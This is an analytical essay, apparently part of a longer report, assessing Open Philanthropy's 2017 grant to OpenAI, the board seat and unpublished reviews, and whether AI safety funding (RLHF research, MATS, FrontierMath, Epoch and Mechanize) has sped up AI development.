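| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) | Open Philanthropy's share of contributions |
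|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 | none |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 | 30% |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 | 30% |

The grant was more than twice the total contributions OpenAI reported for 2016, the year before the grant was announced. It made up 23% of the $130.5 million the nonprofit raised over the four years. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early donor, gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths as large.

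The money became more important after Musk stopped giving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2026 that Musk had cut off donations of $5 million a quarter, The Mendocino Voice reported. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have replaced half the lost money. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. It names Good Ventures among the major donors.

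Altman told the court that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash". Musk was suing him, so he had a reason to make Musk's withdrawal sound damaging. But the filings support his claim. OpenAI spent more than it took in during 2018 and ended the year with net assets equal to about two weeks of spending.

### What would have happened without the grant

Critics say the grant helped OpenAI advance and so may have sped up AI development generally. The fullest reply came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had reread messages from around 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky. The commenter put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That is almost certainly right, since OpenAI began in 2015, before the grant. It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done with $30 million less.

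The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit company sooner. The tax filings allow a rough estimate of how much sooner. The first two payments came to $20 million by the end of 2018. OpenAI was spending about $4.3 million a month that year, so those payments were enough for between four and five months of spending. The whole $30 million was enough for about seven months.

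OpenAI had reasons to create a company in any case. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, its founders began to worry in 2017 that donations would not be enough to develop artificial general intelligence, and they discussed a for-profit arm. They announced one in March 2019. OpenAI wrote this account as part of its legal fight with Musk, but the low contributions in the filings make the worry believable.

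The commenter also suggested that the original donors could have given more, since they had pledged up to $1 billion between them. This looks weaker after the 2026 testimony. Musk, one of those donors, had stopped giving within months of the grant. OpenAI also raised only about half of what it wanted in 2018, even with Open Philanthropy's help.

Another forum user answered that money and luck can partly replace each other in research. When an expensive experiment fails, a lab with cash left can adjust the method and try again, while a poorer one may have to give up. The user compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. In this analogy, each draw cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that would attract much larger investors.

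With these invented odds, the grant's effect depends on how much other money OpenAI had. Its other contributions from 2016 to 2019 came to about $100 million. A hundred draws would give a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough and 130 draws a 73% chance, so the grant would have added about ten percentage points. If OpenAI could have spent the full $1 billion, a breakthrough would have been almost certain anyway and the grant would have added practically nothing. The user accepted that the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million, but the filings suggest that it did not for the first few years.

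The first commenter thought the urn was a bad comparison. A laboratory only has to persuade someone to fund its next stage before its money runs out, and it can do that without a spectacular result. The commenter had served on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen it raise several rounds of funding on modest milestones and an investor's excitement about the story. OpenAI had a stronger team and better-known founders, so it could probably have done the same.

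A third participant asked why OpenAI would have given up a board seat if it could easily have found the money elsewhere. The first commenter replied that young organisations commonly offer seats to major backers, and that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join without pressing it. Still, even if OpenAI did not urgently need the money in early 2017, it could have been short of cash a year later.

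OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant, but the grant probably gave it several extra months as a nonprofit. It isn't clear whether those months sped up AI development or slowed it down. They may have allowed research that later helped OpenAI attract investors, but they may also have delayed the for-profit company and the much larger sums that came with it. Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, testified that he was not sure OpenAI would exist in its present form without Microsoft's investment, according to Courthouse News' *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI*. If OpenAI did need that investment, its timing may have mattered more than the $30 million.

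The first commenter hoped that the grant had slowed AI down, but referred to the funder as "we" and so was not an impartial judge. No one has published an independent estimate of the grant's effect.

Some critics think the grant did more harm by endorsing OpenAI than by funding it. Safety-minded people may have taken jobs there because a funder they trusted had backed it, and some of them then spent years on capabilities work. The labour of many skilled researchers could easily be worth more than $30 million. But the critics' evidence is mainly impressions from conferences and job boards, and OpenAI would have attracted many of the same people without Open Philanthropy's approval. A survey of early employees could show how many the endorsement influenced.

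### The board seat

Open Philanthropy valued the partnership more than the money, so the grant's success depends mainly on what Karnofsky did as a director. Outsiders know very little about this. The commenter who reread the 2016 messages said Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Another forum user recalled that an Open Philanthropy researcher had described positive changes at OpenAI but could not give details because of a confidentiality agreement. Neither account identifies a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was on its board.

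His view of the organisation may also have been limited, though the evidence is slight. In 2022, after he had left the board, someone asked him about agreements that stopped former OpenAI employees from criticising it. He said he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. Someone responsible for overseeing safety would want to know whether people who left with concerns were free to voice them, though the practice may have begun after he left the board, and directors do not normally read every departing employee's contract.

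The filings collected by ProPublica list Karnofsky as a director of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He left because of a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had worked at OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic's founding in 2017, but Open Philanthropy already knew that Karnofsky, its own director, had close family ties to OpenAI's staff. Its public explanation of the grant named no successor and did not say what would happen to the partnership if he had to leave. One commenter later argued that the grant was reasonable and that the mistake was giving up the board seat without much resistance.

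Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. An outside writer speculated, based only on her previous job, that Karnofsky had recommended her as his replacement. The filings show only that both served as directors that year. If the guess is right, the grant may have influenced OpenAI's governance for two more years.

In November 2023 the board, which still included Toner, dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days, after many employees objected. By 2024, Altman and Adam D'Angelo were the only directors who had served with Karnofsky.

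The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had moved too quickly to hold a full inquiry or let him answer their concerns.

Testimony in 2026 made the directors' worries look more serious. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for the directors (Geo News, *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

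Critics of the grant take Altman's return as proof that the board seat achieved little. A defender replied that prediction markets had shown a realistic chance that Altman would stay out, and that people would have judged the grant very differently if he had. This is a fair warning against judging a risky decision only by its result. But to credit the grant with the attempt to remove Altman, a defender would also have to show that Karnofsky had influenced Toner's appointment and that the board would have acted differently without her. The attempt may also have done harm, because it left Altman in a stronger position.

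In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have sidelined the nonprofit board. The attorneys general of two states blocked that plan, and the restructuring that OpenAI completed in 2025 kept a role for the board. Tyler Whitmer, a critic of OpenAI's plans, thought this much better than the original proposal but in some sense a catastrophe compared with what the founders had promised in 2015. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit over the change (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Public officials preserved what remained of the nonprofit's control, and nothing suggests that they relied on anything Open Philanthropy had arranged in 2017.

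### The promised reviews

Open Philanthropy listed three questions that it would ask as the grant went on:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How closely did Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders on the main issues about AI risk?

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. In the deeper review, it would assess whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing the risks of AI, and whether its own involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI to become one.

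These questions are better than what many funders provide. But Open Philanthropy set no probabilities and did not say what answers would make the grant a failure. The question about OpenAI's leading position is also a weak test of whether the grant did good, since OpenAI could lead the field while making it more dangerous. The question about concrete differences was the most useful, because a reviewer could have answered it with a list of decisions.

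The grant's three years ended in 2020. Magnuson (2022) searched Open Philanthropy's website and the Effective Altruism Forum for the review without success, then asked in July 2022, in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, whether anyone had seen it. Nobody who replied produced it, and it has not come to light since. Open Philanthropy may have carried out some or all of the reviews privately.

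Open Philanthropy's grants database showed no further grant to OpenAI, which one forum user took as a sign that the funder had not found OpenAI a positive force. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had created a company in 2019 and could raise far more from investors than from a foundation. Open Philanthropy therefore had little reason to renew the grant, even if it was very pleased with the results.

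Confidentiality partly explains Open Philanthropy's silence. Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board when the deeper review was due, and a director cannot publish what other directors say in meetings. The board seat gave Open Philanthropy better private information about its grantee but made that information harder to share. Open Philanthropy could still have said whether its own thinking had changed without revealing anything about OpenAI's meetings.

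Karnofsky gave a short public defence in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, some months before the board dismissed Altman. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also distinguished OpenAI's overall effect from the effect of the grant, which was largely about taking part in early decisions. He did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

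This defence addresses the questions from 2017, so Karnofsky was not inventing a new standard of success. But he named no decision he had changed, and he was judging a grant he had championed, to an organisation on whose board he had sat. Parts of the defence are also hard to test, because nobody can observe the company that would have replaced OpenAI, and Karnofsky did not say which precedents he had in mind or whether the partnership contributed to them.

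He still believes in the general strategy. In July 2025, when he was working at Anthropic, he argued that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others can copy, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering evidence about what advanced AI can do. OpenAI may have done some of these things, but to credit the grant, a review would have to show that Open Philanthropy's involvement made them more likely.

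### What the case says about the five predictions

The grant is the strongest evidence for the prediction that a funder will seldom review its past grants. It was by far the largest AI grant of the programme's early years, and Open Philanthropy had promised to review it, but no review has been made public more than six years after the grant's term ended. Hits-based giving does not excuse this, and the board's confidentiality and the awkwardness of criticising a partner are at least as likely as hits-based giving to be the cause.

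The grant also fits much of the prediction about associates. OpenAI employed two of Open Philanthropy's advisers when it received the grant, and the official with the closest ties became the link between the two organisations. No one can say whether an equally promising group of strangers would have done worse, because OpenAI had almost no equivalent.

The prediction about unexamined harm fits what Open Philanthropy published in 2017. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI as working mainly to advance the state of the art, but did not discuss whether $30 million might bring dangerous AI closer. It may have considered this privately, and Karnofsky discussed it when Patel asked him six years later. But the original explanation should have covered the grant's main risk, especially since Open Philanthropy had promised to consider the worst plausible outcome of every project.

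The case is some evidence against the prediction that funders define success after seeing the results, because Open Philanthropy published its questions before it knew the answers. It did not publish the answers, which is a separate fault.

The prediction that the grant would receive little investigation has little support. Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office, spoke with its leaders and consulted several other organisations, including AI laboratories and safety groups. They may have relied too much on OpenAI's other sources of money, which Open Philanthropy described as significant. Those sources had supplied only $13.8 million in 2016, and the largest of them, Musk, was about to stop giving. But staff could hardly have known that, and a more thorough investigation would not have told them what Karnofsky could achieve on the board.

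## Have other AI safety grants sped up the development they were meant to make safer?

Critics say that AI safety grants other than the one to OpenAI have also sped up AI development. If they are right, the arithmetic behind hits-based giving needs changing, because Karnofsky's simple example assumed that a failed grant achieves nothing rather than doing harm.

A hypothetical grant with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of +10. If it also has a 30% chance of doing 40 units of harm, its expected value falls to −2 (0.1 × 100 − 0.3 × 40). The chance of a hit is the same, but the funder should now reject the grant even if it costs nothing.

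A funder that made 100 such grants would expect ten hits worth 1,000 units and 30 harmful grants that did 1,200 units of damage. It could truthfully publish a list of ten successes even though its grants had done more harm than good overall. An outsider who counted only hits and misses would see ten hits and 90 misses, whether or not any of the misses had done damage.

The comparison with venture capital is weaker here too. Investors can lose only the money they put in, while a grant can do harm that far exceeds the amount given, and most of that harm falls on other people. In AI safety, the same success may even do both good and harm, since a technique that makes an AI system behave better may also make it easier to sell.

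Not all funders consider faster AI progress harmful. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities include "speed limits" and off-switches for AI, while Schmidt Sciences funds both safety research and work to accelerate AI capabilities. The critics think faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI systems and to write rules for them.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The longest-running dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people choose the better of two answers from an AI model. Researchers use these choices to train a second model that predicts what people will prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

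Paul Christiano, one of the two Open Philanthropy advisers who worked at OpenAI, developed the technique there from 2017. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, started a larger team in 2018 to apply it to language models. Open Philanthropy's grant was unrestricted, so some of it may have supported this work.

Christiano wanted to build safety methods in which people, perhaps with help from AI, judge what a system does. Most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical, so he set out to show that the simplest version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

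Christiano defended the work that same month in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). He argued that researchers learn more by building a basic solution and seeing how it fails than by debating how it might fail. He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF for products, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became valuable. He also worried that holding it back would lead people to underestimate AI, making progress slower at first but more abrupt later.

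In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But he called them wild guesses, and he was judging his own work.

Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format and ease of access. Christiano accepted the $10 billion estimate once Habryka explained that he was comparing it with a total of $200–500 billion, but thought the effect on timing was smaller than Habryka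 did.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone else would have done the work on RLHF. Habryka pointed out that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the team behind ChatGPT would have found RLHF or an equally good method without him.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was a partial test. Habryka believed that Microsoft had released it without RLHF, and he considered it too erratic to be a viable product. Another commenter blamed poor training, because earlier models without RLHF had not shown some of the same faults. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without RLHF, with equal care, and measuring how often each version did something that would stop a company from selling it.

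Christiano conceded that the more ambitious methods he hoped to build on RLHF did not work well until models were about 100 times larger than he had expected. He found this the most convincing argument against the work's value, because safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and done something else in the meantime.

RLHF clearly helped OpenAI's products. The evidence is much weaker on how much safety researchers sped up its arrival, and weaker still on what Open Philanthropy's money contributed.

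### Graduates who join AI companies

Training programmes could speed up AI development by preparing people for jobs making AI more powerful. Open Philanthropy said in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* that it was unclear whether transformative AI would go well or badly, and that it wanted to support people who could improve the odds. A graduate who joins an AI company may improve or worsen those odds, depending on the job.

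The best public figures come from MATS, the training programme that Berger gave as his favourite example of an early bet. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four cohorts (46%) answered a survey. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents worked on making AI systems safe, either in a job or independently, and only one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

Two more people, who had answered too late for the statistics, were later added to the capabilities group, bringing it to three. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, though one of them combined this with alignment research. The third worked with start-ups that were meant to improve safety. Three out of 74 would be about 4%. But roughly 85 alumni had not answered by the time of the original analysis, and those working on capabilities may have been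 less willing to tell a safety programme about their work.

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows in total and says about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. According to a separate MATS announcement, the 80% figure covers only people who graduated before 2025. It does not separate safety staff at AI companies from researchers elsewhere, or show what the other 20% do.

Comparing MATS fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show the programme's effect better than even a complete count of graduates at AI companies, because some graduates might have joined those companies anyway. If the same share of both groups ended up in capabilities work, the programme probably did not push people into it.

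The harm from the known cases is likely to be small. Christiano guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but that he had sped it up by only a few days. Three recent graduates have probably had a much smaller effect, unless his guess of a few days is far too low.

### FrontierMath

A benchmark can speed up development because it lets a company see where its models are weak and whether a change has helped. It can also become training material, because it contains tasks and a way to score the results. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a task, scores the result, and adjusts the model to make high scores more likely.

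SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the executive behind a recent deal in this business claimed "a model can learn almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored". He had an interest in saying so, since his company sells such tasks. But if the claim is even roughly true, a good test of a model would also work well for training it.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for them until December, just before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI can see the solutions to all of them except 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about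 the arrangement. Epoch admitted that it should have told them more.

OpenAI could therefore have trained on FrontierMath, but that is not evidence that it did. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally promised not to, and an OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the problems to guide its work on o3. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test.

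If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see than on the 50 protected ones, that would suggest it was trained on the answers. Equal scores would rule that out, but OpenAI could still have used the benchmark to decide what to improve.

One critic, quoted in *bruce's Shortform*, described what OpenAI had received from effective altruism as "first funding, then talent, then PR, and now this". The complaint is partly unfair, because OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI says in *Our funding* that it tries to charge companies at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidising them. But the same page lists a $70,000 donation from Open Philanthropy for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, after OpenAI's involvement had become public.

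Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI. It chooses them because they improve public understanding. The aim is coherent, but a funder that wants to reduce risk has to decide for itself whether better public information justifies the help these projects may give developers.

The same problem affects some benchmarks for AI agents. Open Philanthropy counted these benchmarks as a success in 2024, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were using them. That is good news if the companies used them only to look for dangers, but evidence of harm if they also used them to make agents more capable.

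### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 three people who had worked at Epoch, co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company whose stated goal was "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor.

Mechanize builds simulated work tasks, mainly in software engineering, and sells them to leading AI companies, which use the scores to train their models. This is capabilities work, and it seems to be an important kind. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent gains to companies' greater use of reinforcement learning.

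No public record shows that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize, but it had given Epoch about $13.3 million before April 2025, which helped pay for the Mechanize founders' earlier work there. Critics feared that this work had contributed directly to Mechanize. The founders took their expertise with them, but that does not show that they used anything Epoch had kept private.

Defenders answered that Epoch had never promised to slow AI down. Open Philanthropy classed its $6.9 million grant to Epoch in 2023 as work on AI risk, but described the purpose as understanding the pace of AI progress and forecasting its economic effects. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said after the launch that he had grown more sceptical of the risk as he learned more, and that on balance he supported faster development. One forum user asked whether an organisation in this position should offer to return unspent money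 to donors who had given on a different understanding.

The funding continued after the departure. Epoch lists another $34.6 million from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving since the start of April 2025, 72% of everything it has received from them. The latest payment, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost exactly a third of the $68 million grant announced this year, so more payments will probably follow. Coefficient Giving may have good reasons to think Epoch's data are worth the risk, but it has not published what it learned from Mechanize.

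Other companies sell similar products. *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’* (Lazarus, 2026) describes one of them, Deeptune. Mercor, a much larger company, announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune. AI developers could therefore get training tasks without Mechanize, which suggests that its effect on the pace of AI is modest. Estimating the effect properly would require knowing whether Mechanize's tasks were better than its rivals' or available sooner.

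The founders answered their critics in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), where they complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or text for them to respond to. In the title, they call safety advocates' warnings unfalsifiable, an objection that critics also raise against hits-based funders.

The same person can also have a role in both safety funding and AI development. Marcus Abramovitch, for example, is a reviewer for grantmaking.ai and an investor in Mechanize.

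### Laboratories founded in the name of safety

Some donors have supported companies that build advanced AI because they hoped a careful company would lead the field. Such a company needs powerful models to have any influence, so it has to compete with other AI companies, which may speed up in response. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI fits this pattern, and so does Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, though it was not a grant.

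When Mechanize launched, Jeroen W feared "another situation like Anthropic" (*Jeroen W's Shortform*), in which people connected with effective altruism start a company that makes AI more powerful instead of safer. Christiano partly shared the concern. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was based on their role in training language models, rather than their work on RLHF.

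Companies founded by safety-minded people have almost certainly made AI more powerful. It is harder to know what their founders, staff and rivals would have done if those companies had not been founded. Finding out would require evidence from inside the rival companies, such as documents showing whether they built or released a model sooner because of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Three replies to the critics

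Published guesses about acceleration vary widely. The last row comes from a forum user discussing the grant to OpenAI, who thought the money itself had mattered relatively little.

| Cause | Who made the guess | How much sooner powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
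| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | About 8–16 weeks |
| Everyone at OpenAI with effective altruist or longtermist motives | A forum user | 6 months to 3 years |

Defenders often reply that the work would have happened anyway. To support this, they would need to show who else was close to doing it and how long those people would have taken. The reply also limits how much credit the work can receive. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his contribution was merely neutral. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, even if someone would eventually have done them.

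A funder cannot consistently claim credit for speeding up a safety technique while ignoring the commercial use that came sooner as a result. Christiano's position is consistent, because he thought RLHF had little commercial value in its early years. Safety researchers could get a head start without helping companies much, and companies would have developed RLHF themselves by the time they needed it. His defence depends on companies having it in time. If OpenAI would have had to delay ChatGPT by a year without the earlier research, that research also sped up the product.

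Others reply that a small change in speed matters less than which company is ahead. Suppose that each year of delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that having a more careful company in the lead would reduce it by five. A grant that brought powerful AI forward by a week would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.4% chance of putting the careful company ahead. If it brought AI forward by six months, that chance would have to exceed 10%. Defenders would have to show that the favoured company behaves differently when caution requires sacrifices, and that the grant made its lead more likely.

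Intuition is a poor guide to these trade-offs. In the discussion of the OpenAI grant, one person thought it would be well worth speeding up the race by 0.001% to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Another thought a 0.1% speed-up would probably outweigh the same gain, but said a decent counterargument could change their mind.

The remaining reply is that safety research needs strong models. Christiano expects most of the useful work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. His own experience supports this, since his more ambitious methods started to work only on larger models. But this is mainly a reason to give safety researchers access to the best existing models. To justify making stronger models arrive sooner, a defender would have to show that researchers learn enough from them to make up for the lost preparation time.

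### What funders check before they pay

At least one funder says it considers this harm. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8–10 million on projects in forecasting and tools for better reasoning. In its call for projects, it wrote that it had "seriously considered the risk" that the projects might accelerate AI capabilities, for instance by generating something useful for training. The statement does not show how often staff have rejected a project because of that risk.

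Other calls had rules for particular kinds of work. In its call for tests of AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy required new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risks, to measure what AI agents can do, and to be difficult, valid and scientifically sound. The first rule helps exclude tests with no bearing on safety. But a benchmark that met all of them could also give developers an excellent target, so the risk depends heavily on who can see the questions and answers. In its call for technical research, Open Philanthropy set separate eligibility criteria for each research area.

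SFF goes further in one respect by consulting its outside panel about possible harm. An outside opinion is especially useful here because a grant investigator who is excited about a project may overlook how a company could exploit it.

No AI safety funder appears to have published an estimate of how much its own grants have sped up AI. The guesses in the table came from a researcher defending his work and from people arguing in comment threads. Funders could start with an easier estimate, the probability that an AI company will use a grant's results to train or sell a model within two years. Coefficient Giving's investigators could add this to the predictions they already make about what grantees will do. Reviewers could then start with the grants whose results a company had used, although such use would not prove that a grant had done harm.
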